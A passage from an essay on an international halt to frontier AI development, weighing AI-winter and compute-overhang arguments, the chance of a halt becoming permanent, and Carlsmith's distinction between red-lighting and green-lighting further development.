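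The fear of a winter and the fear of an overhang weaken each other as arguments against a halt, though people sometimes use them together. If investment collapses, far fewer chips pile up and the jump when the halt ends is smaller. If chips keep piling up, investors evidently still expect AI development to resume. Leicht describes a version of the restart problem that avoids this conflict, in which motivated people look for other ways to build advanced AI after the current industry has shrunk. They might succeed in countries or government programmes where outsiders have less influence over the result.

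Grace is probably right that a halt would not accidentally become permanent. Too many governments and companies would want it to end, and methods would slowly improve even under restrictions. A halt of several decades is easier to imagine, especially under the draft treaty, which would let either founding country block an end to the halt. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. People who expect it to cure most diseases safely would see the delay as lost lives, while those who expect it to kill everyone would see the extra decades as a gain.

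Governments could reduce the risk that a moratorium becomes permanent by deciding early how development would resume. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body would find green-lighting much harder, because it would have to evaluate new models without making countries share their algorithms and other secrets. The body might also concentrate a lot of power in whoever ran it. Governments could put off these problems by only stopping progress at first, but Carlsmith warns that they would need answers fairly quickly if some development continued despite the stop.
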